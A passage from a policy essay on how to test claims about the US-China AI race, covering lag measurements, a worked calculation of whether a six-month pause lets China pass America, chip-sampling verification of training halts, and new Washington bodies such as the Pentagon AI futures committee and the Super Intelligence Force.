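| China is racing to AGI | Competing estimates, adversarial collaboration | Will Beijing pool companies' chips in one state project by the end of 2027? | Leaders may not have decided |
| China would not slow | Talks joined to inspection | Will both countries halt their largest training runs for a month and admit inspectors? | Weak evidence about a longer halt |
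| Being first is decisive | Company records, red teams, scored forecasts | How much faster did AI make a company's own research this year? | Depends on systems nobody has built |

Testing the lag mostly means doing regularly what government institutes and Epoch AI already do. The main improvement would be to let critics help choose the tests. If supporters and opponents of chip controls each picked half of a private set of questions, and the testers fixed the list before running any model, neither side could easily blame an unwelcome result on the other's choices. The testers could also publish the lag under both a strict and a generous rule for what counts as catching up.

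Many people who say that China is catching up base the claim on factors other than model tests, such as China's engineers and its electricity. Zilan Qian examines these arguments in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. As for the engineers, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

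Qian is arguing for one side, and a large supply of electricity could matter more in ten years than it does now. Scored forecasts suit this dispute well. Someone who thinks electricity will soon make a difference should be willing to give a probability that the lag will fall below four months by the end of 2027. Anthropic, in an essay on competition with China, calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for building frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. If that is right, and the lead in chips grows, the lag should grow too. After ten or so questions like this, readers would have some idea which side understood the subject better.

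A forecast can't settle what Chinese leaders want, so a pair of competing estimates is the better device here. One team would argue that Beijing is running a crash programme to build AGI, and the other that it is not. Both would work from the same file and reply to each other in writing. Before starting, they would use an adversarial collaboration to agree on which observations count as evidence. Reaching that agreement was the hard part of the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk.

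An observation is a good test of a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing would pool companies' chips in a single state project within a year if it had a crash programme, and a 10 per cent chance if it did not. A reader who thinks a crash programme is 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 86 per cent if the pooling happens and lower it to 31 per cent if a year passes without it. A rise in government spending on AI, which is likely with or without a crash programme, should hardly change the estimate. These figures are invented, but a team that refuses to give its own has not explained how much its evidence should change a reader's mind.

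Some advocates of racing would reject the exercise. Michael Kuiken sits on the commission that urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. He told Axios (2025) that he had advised his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for warning. This is a sensible caution about how much the agencies can see, since they misjudged Iraq's weapons and many other things. But it has the same flaw as a basis for policy that Team B's argument about submarine detection had, because no amount of evidence that China is behind will reassure someone who assumes that a surprise is always coming.

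Competing estimates are also limited because Chinese leaders may not have decided whether they want AGI, and plans change, as the Soviet plan for the SS-16 missile did. The teams should therefore estimate the present plan and the next few decisions separately, and be scored only on the decisions.

The claim about decisive advantage is the hardest to test because it concerns AI that does not exist. Part of it could be measured now if AI companies let outsiders examine how much the companies' own models speed up their research. A red team could examine the military part by working out, as Beijing or Washington would, what a country could do with a seven-month lead and how its rival would respond. Such work seems scarce even for simpler questions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or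 prolong a war.

### An illustration: "if we pause for six months, they pass us"

People who oppose a pause often treat the size of the lead as all that matters. In the essay that Qian discusses, Dario Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

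Whether a six-month pause would let China pass America depends on how many months China lags (L) and what fraction of its normal pace it would keep during the pause (s). After six months, China would be 6s − L months ahead, or still behind if the result is negative. The figures below illustrate this with lags of four and seven months, both within the range that testers have reported, and with half pace, a guess at what would happen if Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models.

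| Lag at the start | China keeps its full pace | China keeps half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 2 months ahead | China 1 month behind |
| 7 months | China 1 month behind | China 4 months behind |

China passes America in only one of the four cases. To pass, it would need to keep more than two-thirds of its pace if it started four months behind, and to speed up if it started seven months behind.

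If the two lags are equally likely, and so are the two paces, the claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true. That may be too high, because the lag and the pace are probably connected. If copying keeps the lag short, a short lag makes it more likely that China would slow down without American models to copy. With a 70 per cent chance of half pace when the lag is four months, the claim's chance of being true falls to 15 per cent.

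Two considerations support opponents of a pause. A company that copies American models can keep copying those already on sale, so it might slow down only after drawing level with them. If it started four months behind, it would catch up after four months of a six-month pause and gain another month in the remaining two at half pace, ending one month ahead instead of one behind. AI could also speed up China's own research during the pause. At 1.2 times its normal pace, China would narrowly pass America even from seven months behind.

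A test of the claim therefore has to measure China's dependence on American models as well as the lag, and nobody has published a good measure of dependence. There are several ways to get a partial one:

- An outside examiner could go through American companies' records to see how much suspected copying took place. This would establish the volume of copying but not how much the copiers gained.
- When an American company blocks the accounts it suspects, testers could check whether the Chinese models that follow improve more slowly on private tests. Other things will change at the same time, and some companies will find another way in.
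- A laboratory could train two small, identical models, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and compare them. The result might not hold for very large models.

The estimates would have wide margins of error, but people who confidently say that a pause would give China the lead already rely on an unstated estimate of dependence, usually zero.

### Would a rival slow down?

Only an actual halt can fully show how a rival would respond to one. An invitation to inspect, like the one that let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, can provide some evidence while requiring the side that offers it to give up little.

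Some people who take the rivalry seriously have proposed a similar approach to AI. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence could not be won, "only survived". He favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence and thought a deal might be possible with appropriate verification. His testimony is more useful than that of a campaigner for a pause would be, because he was also urging the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster.

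Most proposals for verification start from computing power, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account of its training. They would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

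Sampling works well if the list of chips is complete. If one chip in every thousand has taken part in a forbidden training run, inspecting 3,000 chips at random will find at least one such chip 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Sampling cannot detect chips that are missing from the list, and a rival might not need many. An Nvidia H100, a chip that companies have used widely for AI since 2023, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second if it runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. In three months, about 1,900 of them could have done the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimated for training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 implies about 21,000 chips over the same period.

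A limit on the largest training runs looks easier to verify than a general halt, but it would not stop researchers from finding better methods on a few hundred chips. So inspectors probably could not confirm that Chinese progress had stopped, though they might be able to confirm that China had given up something valuable. That would be useful evidence against the claim that it never would.

The two governments could also run a trial by agreeing to stop training runs above a stated size for one month, with inspection. If China cheated and kept its full pace, America's lead would shrink from four months to three, or from seven to six. If China complied, that would be weak evidence about a longer pause, because a government that meant to break a long agreement might keep a short one to win trust. The trial would be better evidence of what inspectors could and could not see. Each side would also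 learn something if the other refused to let inspectors in.

Official talks between the two countries have produced nothing of this type so far. Even the November understanding on military AI has no published text to check either side's conduct against.

### Proposals and bodies in Washington

American intelligence agencies comment publicly on Chinese AI. Their 2026 annual threat assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A phrase like that conveys importance but contains no estimate that anyone could later score.

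In December 2025, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed something closer to a real estimate. U.S. Congress' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) would require the Director of National Intelligence to produce a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems within 180 days. The estimate would have to cover political and ethnic bias in Chinese models, their use for surveillance and influence, and the risks of their global spread, but not how far behind China is or whether it is trying to build AGI. The bill's wording on bias, "whether and to what extent" Chinese systems are biased, would allow a reassuring answer. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

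U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, created a Pentagon committee that must assess adversaries' possible paths in military AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI. An earlier Senate version would have had the committee assess adversaries' progress "towards the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", which assumed that they had that goal. The final text added "any" and so left open whether they did, unlike Team B's mandate, which did not leave its answer open.

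Other features of the committee are less encouraging. Its named members are all senior Pentagon officials, such as the deputy secretary and the vice chiefs of the armed services. Their superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems do not reliably do what people intend. He had therefore published an answer to one of the questions before the committee was due to exist.

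Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, add that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. It may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law did not require an announcement. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold see some hope in congressional pressure, as Senator Jim Banks had already asked Hegseth for a briefing. They also see some in the Pentagon's past use of similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

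Unlike Team B, the committee could publish dated forecasts in January, such as the lag it expects by the autumn, and report on their accuracy before it closes. The law requires the unclassified part of its report to be public, and the committee continues until the end of 2027.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump wrote that it would coordinate the government's work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

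According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter gives it 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. The vice chairmen are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, are outside participants. Two Democrats in Congress doubted that the Force would lead to enforceable protections.

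None of the reported topics is an estimate of China's progress, aims or likely response. The Force's stated purpose also presupposes a race. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but he is also responsible for any National Intelligence Estimate on whether others are close to being first. If the same man runs the Force and the estimate, readers have reason to suspect that the estimate's conclusion was shaped to suit a policy, which Sherman Kent thought would ruin an estimate's credibility.

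The arrangement could still be useful, because Clayton can order an estimate and make sure the President sees it. He could also help with a problem earlier estimators never faced. The lag depends on America's position as well as China's, and the most advanced American models are inside private companies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relayed a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models. If they got one, they could compare both sides' unreleased systems, at least roughly.

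By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a report or an estimate from the Force. If its 120 days started with the announcement, they end around the beginning of February, within days of the Pentagon committee's deadline.

### Objections

Much of the relevant evidence is secret, including what the agencies know about hidden Chinese projects and what American companies have not released, so it makes sense to divide the work. Anyone can test an open model. A panel with security clearances could examine the rest and publish its conclusions with probabilities attached, much as Congress has required a public report from the Pentagon committee. Outsiders would still have to take part of the result on trust, so the mix of people on the panel matters more when the evidence is secret. Refusing to publish anything has drawbacks too. In 1976 the CIA declined to declassify Team B's report, and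 the public got a one-sided version through leaks.

AI also changes quickly, so a panel that took twelve weeks, as Team B did, might describe models that nobody uses any more. This is a strong objection to a single large commission, but regular testing can be faster. The British and American institutes published results on Kimi K3's hacking a week after its release. Estimating what Chinese leaders want would take longer, but their aims probably change more slowly than models do.

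Capture by AI companies is harder to prevent, because testers need the companies' cooperation and may lose access if they embarrass one. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called on agencies, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Such ties would give estimators better information about American models, but also a reason to avoid conclusions the companies dislike.

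Safety advocates could also capture a test. Foundations that worry about AI pay for much of the independent research, and their staff would welcome evidence that China would agree to slow down. A sponsor from each camp, public lists of funders and a record of scored forecasts would all help, though scores accumulate too slowly to stop a biased panel in its first year.

China has no public body that tests its own leaders' beliefs about America, and it is unlikely to create one soon. Critics could fairly complain that America would be examining its assumptions alone, but American officials would still gain from knowing the true lag. The main loss is that Chinese officials may go on believing that America would never slow down. An American panel can't correct that belief, but published tests and admitted inspectors might, if the Chinese side can check them.

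Leaders may also ignore the results. Israeli officers reportedly set aside their own devil's advocate's doubts in 2023, and Congress moved the other way despite the Gates panel's accurate findings. The best protection is to agree beforehand what result would change the decision. Several people in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable about slowing down, but none of the people she asked there had a clear answer about how big it would have to be. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which sets no threshold either. An official without a threshold can accept every measurement of the lead and never act on one. An official who had written one down, such as a lead of eight months on private tests for two quarters running, would at least have to explain a change of mind.

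### When a party refuses a test

Someone might use a race claim to justify taking a risk but refuse a test that could check it. For example, an AI company might accuse Chinese competitors of copying but keep its records from an examiner, or an official might insist that Beijing would cheat but decline to discuss inspection. The refusal is evidence about the person or company making the claim, and at most indirectly about China.

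How much a refusal shows depends on the other reasons for refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that a party with good evidence would refuse a test 40 per cent of the time, because it feared for its secrets or distrusted the testers, and that a party without good evidence would refuse 80 per cent of the time. After a refusal, someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely that the party had good evidence should lower that to 33 per cent. If cleared examiners and a jointly chosen panel removed those worries, a party with good evidence might refuse only 10 per cent of the time. If a party without it still refused 80 per cent of the time, the estimate after a refusal should fall to 11 per cent. Organisers who want a refusal to be informative therefore have to offer a test that is cheap, safe and fair.

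The claim could still be true. China might be about to overtake America even if everyone who says so is bluffing. A reader should disregard the party's confidence and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

The same rule applies to people who say that China would gladly stop. If a campaigner cannot name any Chinese action that would change his mind, his claim is as hard to test as Kuiken's advice to expect a surprise. The rule would also apply to Beijing if it dismissed American fears as invented and then refused a reciprocal inspection that protected its secrets. Beijing has good reason to keep foreigners out of its data centres whatever it is building, so its refusal would be weaker evidence than an American company's refusal to open its records to an American examiner.
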